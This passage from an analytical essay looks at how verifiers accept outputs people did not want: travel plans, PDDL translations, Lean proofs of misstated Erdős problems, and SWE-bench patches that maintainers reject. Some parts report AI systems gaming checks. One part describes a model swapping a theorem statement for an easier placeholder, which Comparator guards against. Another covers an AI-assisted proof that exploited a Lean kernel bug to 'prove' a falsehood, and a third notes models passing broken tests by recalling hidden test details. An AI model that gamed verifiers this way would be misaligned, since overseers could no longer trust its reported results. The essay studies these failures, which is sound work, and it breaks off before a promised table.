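*TripTailor* gives some indication of the gap by comparing plans with real itineraries. Even with complete information about every place in the real itinerary, GPT-4o produced a feasible and rational plan in only 21.5% of cases. Only about 7.5% of its plans were comparable in quality to the real ones. If all of these were among the feasible and rational plans, about two-thirds of the plans that passed the basic checks fell short of the real itineraries. That fraction isn't the rate of false acceptance, because a traveller might accept a plan that is worse than a good real one.

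Other researchers asked people to compare itineraries. For *TripScore* (2025), 203 travel specialists, each with at least two years' experience, ranked the plans in 1,468 pairs. Two specialists agreed 71.69% of the time on average, and all three raters of a pair agreed 59% of the time. *From Feasibility to Desirability* (2026) reports 2,519 comparisons of itineraries for more than 100 American cities. When two people independently judged the same 50 pairs, they agreed on 39. A model trained to predict such choices was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

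These comparisons can't provide a rate of false acceptance either, because the traveller might refuse even the preferred plan in a pair, or accept both. They do establish that U differs from person to person, even among professionals. This is a problem for a travel company that uses one fixed set of critics for all its customers, because A ⊆ U would have to hold for every customer's U. A could then contain only plans that all of them would accept, and there are fewer such plans the more their tastes differ.

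*Trip+* (2026) tests itineraries against individual preferences. Each simulated traveller has a profile with clues about their preferences, and the evaluator scores the itinerary against rules that the planning system can't see. The rules fall into four groups: comfort and pace, convenience of transport, budget and value, and interests. The evaluator averages the scores within each group and then across the groups, so a group with many rules doesn't dominate. The hidden rules catch some omissions that a checklist based on the request would miss. But they are themselves a specification, so the evaluator can't detect flaws that they don't cover.

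### Planetarium: valid files for the wrong problem

In the travel experiments, the checks already existed and the LLM wrote the plans. In another approach, an LLM translates the user's request into PDDL, and a conventional planner solves the resulting problem. The planner is reliable, so the main risk is in the translation. Suppose a user wants to reverse a stack of three blocks, but the LLM mistakenly writes the current arrangement as the goal. The file is valid PDDL, the planner returns a plan with no actions, and VAL accepts the plan because the goal already holds.

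*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures how often the translated problem is the intended one. It contains 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a correct PDDL problem file. The researchers generated the pairs from templates they wrote for 73 kinds of task in three domains: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, such as which block is on which. Others are more abstract, such as a request for all the balls to be in one room.

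Comparing the text of the two files would not work, because different files can describe the same problem. If there are only three blocks, and the goal is to have b1 on b2 and b2 on b3, then b3 must be on the table and nothing can be on b1. It makes no difference whether the file mentions these facts. The test for equivalence therefore has three steps:

1. Turn each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and edges from each fact to the objects it concerns.
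2. Add to each goal all the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. Look for a one-to-one matching between the objects in the two files that makes the graphs identical.

If the description doesn't say which blocks should form a tower, the test compares the initial states and the goals separately, so that any choice of blocks counts as correct.

GPT-4o wrote legal PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its files were equivalent to the intended problem. Accepting every file with a validated plan would therefore have let through nearly four times as many files as were correct. For this reason, Zuo and colleagues argued that plan validators alone can't establish whether a PDDL translation is correct.

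The 24.8% probably overstates how often the resulting plan would have been wrong. Many of the errors came from declaring types for the objects, which the benchmark's versions of the domains don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations. An unnecessary declaration that b1 is a block makes the file incorrect, but a plan for that file might still build the right tower.

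### Translation into PDDL since Planetarium

The figures from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* still cites them. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on samples of 60 Planetarium problems. Their system accepts a file if it is legal, fits the domain and has a plan that VAL accepts, and if an LLM critic also considers it faithful to the description. Otherwise the model receives feedback and can try again, up to three attempts in all. The reference file plays no part in acceptance, so the researchers could use it afterwards to look for false acceptances. The counts below follow from the rates they report for runs in which the model saw no worked example:

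| Model | Files accepted | Accepted but not equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 60 | At least 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 of 59 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 0 |

The repairs don't explain this for the stronger models, since 93% of the files from GPT-5.5 and 97% of those from Opus 4.7 were equivalent to the reference on the first attempt. The samples are small, though, so even with 60 correct files out of 60, the true error rate could be almost 5%.

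Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found similar accuracy with less artificial language. They used goals that video game testers had written informally, and each of the six models translated more than 92% of them correctly. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the remaining failures came from ambiguous wording, which a better translator can't always resolve, and others from things the domain could not express.

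Results are much less clear for PDDL 2.1, an extension of the language that includes durations and numerical quantities. Rosa and colleagues tested 60 such problems. Their system accepted 93% to 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7% to 25% of the files matched the reference. The equivalence test from Planetarium doesn't cover these domains, so the researchers used a stricter comparison that allows different object names but few other differences. A file that fails it may still describe the right problem, so the true error rate is unknown. But some of the common errors would matter to a user. For instance, if the file leaves out the instruction to minimise travel time, a plan with a long detour is still valid.

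The LLM critic was supposed to catch mistakes that the parser, planner and VAL could not. The researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 12 files, of which 3 were unfaithful to the description, and rejected 12, of which 8 were faithful. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, and a stronger model might do better. However, 24 cases are too few to estimate either model's error rate with much confidence.

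All these tests also make the task easier than it would be for a real user, because the model receives a finished domain file in which somebody has already decided which actions are possible and what they do. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, NL-pddlgym, that withholds the preconditions and effects of the actions, so the model has to infer them. An error in a precondition or effect affects every problem in the domain.

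The descriptions in Planetarium also contain everything needed to reconstruct the reference file, because the researchers generated the two together. Each description matches the intent by design, which makes an exact score possible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that no such reference exists for new domains. The traveller who asked for three days in Myrtle Beach never mentioned stairs, so even a perfect translation of her request would omit them.

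*How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) found that travellers sometimes began with incomplete knowledge or unrealistic expectations, and that human travel agents questioned requests that wouldn't work and suggested alternatives. AI tools usually took the stated requirements at face value, and travellers often discovered the problems only after they had a plan.

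## Mathematics: valid proofs of statements nobody meant

A theorem in pure mathematics doesn't depend on facts about the world, so the world assumptions K aren't needed. An accepted proof can therefore disappoint the person who wanted it only if the proof checker made a mistake or the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Lean turns each proof into one long formal object, and its small core program, the kernel, checks that object. A proof can use Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems, and normally relies on only three standard axioms. An author who leaves a gap has to mark it with the word "sorry", which Lean records as an extra axiom, so readers can easily check whether a proof has gaps.

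The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such primes. Mistakes in definitions are harder to spot, since the theorem can still look right. In May 2025, González (2025) told other Lean users in *MENTA v6* that he had formalised a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, without using "sorry". Five minutes later, a reader quoted a code comment describing the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. Even a correct proof about a placeholder establishes nothing about the real zeta function.

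### 63 correct solutions, 13 answers

The best figures on how often this happens come from the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these questions on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that Erdős was sometimes unclear, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of a problem.

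Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried all 700 problems that the website listed as open in early December 2025. They used Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Lean played no part in the filtering. Aletheia has a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, and it passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded these. Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they first narrowed the pool to 27 candidates, which a smaller group of experts examined closely. The final counts were:

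| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Responses that the graders definitely marked correct or incorrect | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

The graders marked the other 12 responses as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

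Aletheia's verifier was not sound, since more than two-thirds of the graded responses were wrong. A perfect proof checker would have accepted only the 63 correct solutions, but 50 of those (79%) answered a question that Erdős did not mean to ask.

The 50 cases are about 7% of the 700 problems examined, so the 79% figure doesn't mean that most problems on the website are misstated. These cases make up such a large share of the successes because a misread problem is often trivial, while the intended one may be too hard for the system. Searching a long list of hard problems for solutions will therefore tend to turn up the misstated ones.

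In some cases the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition or copied something incorrectly. More often the statement used a term with several accepted meanings, and Aletheia chose the wrong one. For example, "convolution" can mean either of two ways of combining functions. Bloom's site explains which conventions it follows, but the researchers had not given Aletheia that information.

Feng and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on Lean. Only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system that had to write formal proofs could use far fewer known results. Many of the problem statements are also open-ended or easy to misread, so an expert would still have to decide whether a verified proof addresses the intended meaning. They conclude that formal verification can't help with flawed statements or with finding out whether somebody has already published a solution.

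That is right about what a checker does to a finished proof, but writing the statement in Lean beforehand could have prevented some of the misreadings. Whoever wrote it would have had to specify which convolution they meant, and someone who knew Bloom's conventions would have chosen correctly. Checking the proof in Lean would also have settled arguments about rigour. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth objected to a step that cited "standard comparison theorems", and the graders still disagreed after discussing it.

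Not all of the 13 solutions that answered the intended question were useful to someone who wanted new mathematics. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature and rediscovered four others that were already known. The remaining four seemed to be new, down from nine before the researchers finished searching the literature. The researchers thought none of the four would justify a research paper by itself.

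### Problem 75: a mistake in the original paper

One of Aletheia's correct solutions was to problem 75, which is about infinite graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them.

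In the version on the website, the task is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts contain large independent sets. More precisely, for every ε > 0, every part with n vertices must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices, once n is large enough.

Aletheia's solution uses a theorem, published by Chris Lambie-Hanson in 2020, that gives graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which a finite part needs many colours only if it is extremely large. Aletheia chose one where a part with n vertices needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. In such a colouring, the vertices with the most common colour form an independent set of size at least n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3). This exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n, so the answer is yes.

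The argument is correct, and the website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but that paper misstated the problem. Erdős had stated it correctly in another 1995 paper and in one from 1982. Feng and colleagues explain that a stronger version of the problem should also have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. A different DeepMind model had solved the stronger version as listed, without that condition. Its proof was valid after the researchers repaired a step, but the graph it constructs has 2^ℵ₁ vertices, which is too many for the intended problem.

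The researchers discovered all this only by consulting outside specialists. The website matched the 1995 paper exactly, so comparing the two would not have revealed the flaw, and Lean would have accepted a proof of the flawed version.

### Problem 124: the easier of two questions

In a better-known case from November 2025, the proof was in Lean. Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Suppose you list the powers of 3, 4 and 7, starting each list with 1, so the list for 3 begins 1, 3, 9, 27. The question is whether you can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding entries from the lists, using each entry at most once. The full problem covers any set of numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they add up to exactly 1.

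Erdős had asked about this in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, but that version excludes the small powers. The sums must still work after removing the 1s, or any fixed number of entries from the start of every list, provided the numbers d have no common factor. Two 1997 problem collections by Erdős alone omit the restriction on small powers.

The problem is easy if small powers are allowed. Put all the entries in order of size and let x be any one of them. The powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so by the condition on the fractions, all the entries before x have a total T of at least x − 1. If those entries can make every number up to T, then adding x lets you make every number up to T + x without a gap, because x is at most T + 1. The same step works for each later entry. If you strike out the small powers, the entries before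 x may no longer add up to x − 1.

Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved the version without the restriction in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, reported the proof on a forum for Lean users on 30 November and asked whether it was a big deal. Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was correct. He also pointed out that the proof was very short, which would be unusual for an interesting open problem.

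About three hours after the first post, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But the AI had solved the easier of two versions, and its solution did not appear to help with the harder one in the 1996 paper. Bloom compared the easier version to a mathematics competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously thought about it before.

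Erdős died in 1996, so we can't ask him which version he intended in the problem published in 1997. Bloom speculated that he may have meant the harder one and written it down wrongly. However, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

### Reviewing the statement first

Mathematicians can also settle what a formal statement should say before anyone tries to prove it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Bloom did this for their benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). A model has to prove or disprove 68 conjectures stated in Lean, all open in August 2026. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom selected the one that represented it best. The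 other 18 came from autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal one, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. Where Erdős's wording covered several questions, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

Another DeepMind team's earlier results suggest why this is worth the trouble. The team ran a proof-searching agent on 353 Erdős statements in Lean and, according to Quanta Magazine, announced in May 2026 that it had resolved nine open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only seven problems among the nine statements, four of them unambiguously resolved. For two others, the agent settled only some parts or a variant, and the main problem is still open.

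The answer to the seventh, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density", the proportion of the whole numbers that a set contains in the long run. Because that proportion may keep fluctuating, mathematicians can use its upper limit, use its lower limit, or consider only sets for which the two agree, which gives an exact density. In one part of the problem, the agent proved the claim for upper density and disproved it for exact density. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, although they gave opposite answers to what looked like one question in English. The question remains open for lower density.

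Epoch's benchmark also guards against a model that swaps the approved statement for an easier one. It uses Comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. Comparator requires the submitted theorem and every definition used to state it to be identical to the approved versions, so a model can't pass by replacing the zeta function with a placeholder. It also rejects extra axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. But Comparator does not check whether the approved statement is correct, so it would not detect the error if Bloom had approved the wrong one.

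GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five models in the original tests, resolved 3% of the conjectures. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, including solutions from outside the benchmark.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

Comparator also relies on the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel turned out to be unsound. The case involved the Collatz conjecture. You start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Collatz conjectured that if you keep doing this, you always reach 1.

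On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The statement was the intended one, but the proof was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain definitions. When a user defined a data type that contained other types, the kernel built a simplified version of the definition and dropped the parts that version didn't need before checking them. Someone could put nonsense in one of those parts and use it to get the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

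Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the nonsensical definition, but a Lean file can contain programs that send definitions directly to the kernel. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the trick worked even with Comparator. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.

The false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. That version had its own bug, unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before. It accepted the kind of nonsense that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

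Larry Paulson, who has spent decades building a rival proof assistant, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past the kernel of a proof assistant. He compared such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails when your own car breaks down. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped the Lean FRO find further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. A second checker therefore makes an error less likely to get through but does not rule one out, especially if somebody is looking for an invalid proof that both will accept.

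In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche like the one behind the Collatz proof, but not errors introduced when con-leche is compiled. The developers therefore also translated con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron and proved that it follows the same algorithm. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the new checker still partly depends on the old one.

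These repairs reduce P(V), the chance that the verifier errs, for every proof, but no repair to the kernel would have shown which version of problem 124 Erdős meant.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers soon had a much larger proof to examine. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at points with real part 1/2, apart from the negative even numbers, where it is known to be zero. The answer matters for understanding how prime numbers are distributed.

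Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reports that the communities had confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that the proof is valid.

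The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge didn't have to write his own version. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it. To check that Alpöge had proved this statement, the community wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche then compared the statement in that file with his theorem, and both found an exact match.

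Mathlib's statement could still be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who kept a public log of the checks, also tested for this. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he checked whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal version had been subtly different, some of these proofs would probably have failed.

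The evidence that the proof itself is valid is also strong. All 175,187 modules compiled, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. Two checkers accepted the complete proof, Nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. They ran on an exported copy that contains no programs, so hidden code in the original files could not have interfered with them. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes an independent rebuild, on a computer with no network connection, that produced a byte-for-byte identical export of more than 61 billion bytes.

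Some of the checks had not finished when Sutherland updated his log on 22 November. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) mentions one of these, a run of the official Lean kernel on the complete export, though that kernel had already accepted every module separately. The day before, the joint statement had listed the official kernel among the checkers of the export. This discrepancy hardly matters for the result, because several other checkers had accepted the whole proof.

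The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. It doesn't cover the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures, so a headline saying that Alpöge proved "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" should be read as carefully as an Erdős problem.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

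The larger open question is what the proof says. After the joint statement, Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that there was still no conventional explanation that people could read. The code compiles, but Alpöge called it "full of garbage" and expected that much of it might prove unnecessary. He has also admitted that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics involved. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considered the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. The proof is already enough for someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, perhaps because their own theorem depends on it, but not for a mathematician who hoped to learn why it is true or to use the ideas elsewhere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft that explains some of the methods.

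## Software tests: patches that pass and are not wanted

Software maintainers have to read, debug and extend the code they accept, whereas a mathematician can rely on a theorem without reading its proof. Maintainers may therefore reject a patch (a proposed change to the code) that passes every test. Software also offers the most direct measurements of how often this happens, because researchers can show maintainers the patches that passed.

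### How SWE-bench turns tests into a verifier

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Users of such a project report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an "issue" on GitHub, the website that hosts the code. A developer then submits a pull request, which contains a patch and often some new tests, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. SWE-bench restores the code to its state before the human fix and gives an AI model the text of the issue. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model's patch must then pass two sets of tests that the model never sees:

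- tests that fail on the old code but pass once someone has fixed the issue correctly
- regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else

The specification S is that all these tests pass, while the user wants the issue resolved. The two can differ because the developer wrote the tests to check one particular patch, and had no reason to allow for other fixes or to look for mistakes that patch didn't contain. So the same tests can be too strong in some respects and too weak in others.

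One task comes from Pylint, which includes a tool that draws diagrams of programs. A user wanted the diagrams to show the types programmers had declared. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that draws the right diagrams fails if its function is called something else. Another task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The human pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fix that bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

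Both tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping the 500 that seemed fair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers took part, with three examining each problem.

The tests can also be too weak. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports the results of running all of each project's tests on patches from three AI tools. Between 7.2% and 8.4% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed a test that the human patch passed.

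In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote harder tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches that the old tests accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the old tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Harder tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 where a new test depended on details of the human patch. They revised or removed those tests.

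### METR's maintainer study

More tests can show that a patch doesn't work, but not whether a project would want it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would ordinary pull requests. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written the patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

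METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to apply their usual standards, except that patches didn't have to include tests. METR could not run the projects' automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers instead that the patches had passed an automated grader.

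Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

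The adjustment depends on a sample of only 47 patches. Their 68% acceptance rate is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If the maintainers accept 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, which is within the range METR found, dividing by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 59%, but dividing by 0.55 gives 73% and dividing by 0.81 gives 49%. The project would then not want somewhere between a quarter and a half of the passing patches.

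The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches as often for models as for humans. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. Maintainers can also accept patches they shouldn't, which would make the models look better. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' patches meant to make software faster, found that only one in nine included a test of speed or another performance property. In most of the merged patches that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code.

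METR also tried a more lenient standard. Maintainers had estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, with human patches averaging about 90%, and METR counted every patch above 80% as a success. The models' scores were still only about half their scores from the automated grader, so the gap doesn't seem to come mainly from maintainers rejecting good patches over a final detail.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

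### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for a failure of core functionality, meaning it had bugs or didn't resolve the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to functional failures. In those cases, the tests missed the kind of error they were supposed to catch.

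The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

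Whether a quality problem makes a patch useless depends on who the user is. The person who reported the bug may be happy with a clumsy patch that fixes it, while the maintainer has to work around the code for years. METR's study measures usefulness to the maintainer.

It also offers a limited check on how often the tests reject valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). The patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, and even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The main analysis assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, and correcting for the 3.7% hardly changes the results.

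METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally receive the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study also used a single agent set-up and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its reviews differed somewhat from real ones because they covered old issues and lacked the usual automatic checks.

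Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. METR calls the evidence for this weak, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that even a tenfold gap would close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. The study can't show whether this gap is closing.

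### The smaller study and the newer models

METR's earlier, smaller comparison, *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects, and 38% of the model's attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches and considered none ready to merge, but only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, the chance that four picked at random would all be unready is 1 in 16.

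These results can't be compared directly with the 2026 figures, because the human patches in the 2025 study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one, and the 2025 study had no baseline for how often reviewers reject good human work. In 2026 METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch had adequate tests of its own, but the 2025 study included this, and all four passing patches fell short. Three of the four also had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to write the original fixes, so a passing patch may still save the maintainer time.

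METR doesn't appear to have repeated the 2026 review with newer models. The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers defined "mergeable" for their own projects. A patch that fails any of their blocking criteria scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, add to the score of a patch that passes all the blocking ones.

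In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By 5 October LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 on a revised version of the benchmark. So newer models write patches that meet more of these standards, though the revision may account for part of the rise. Neither figure measures how often tests accept unwanted patches, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and the failures include patches that ordinary tests would also reject. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1* and now rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

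### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of false rejections. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details, like the function name in the Pylint task. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, as in the SymPy task. The other seven had other flaws.

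The 59.4% comes from a sample of problems that models frequently failed. Tests that reject correct patches make models fail, so problems with such tests are more likely to end up in that sample, and the figure would overestimate the rate for the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* likewise concludes that the audit is informative about how tests go wrong, but that an estimate for the full benchmark would need a representative sample.

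If the audit's engineers were right about the 82 problems, at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. That is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, although the two figures may not cover the same flaws. o3 consistently solved the other 362 problems, so their tests can't be impossible to pass, but they could still be too weak.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A team of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

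Unlike the 59.4%, this figure applies to the whole public set, because the filter covered every task. It could be too low if the filter missed broken tasks among the 445 that nobody reviewed closely. It includes tasks whose tests reject correct fixes as well as tasks whose tests are too weak and accept incomplete ones. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks; in the agent review, the share was 4.1%.

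The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro before the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 70% on the others, so at least 10.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. In others, a model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered it from training. OpenAI had seen signs of this on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

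### How the two errors change a score

If a model writes one patch for each of 100 tasks, its reported benchmark score is the number of wanted patches, plus the false acceptances, minus the false rejections. The table shows how these errors change the score of an imaginary model that writes 40 wanted patches.

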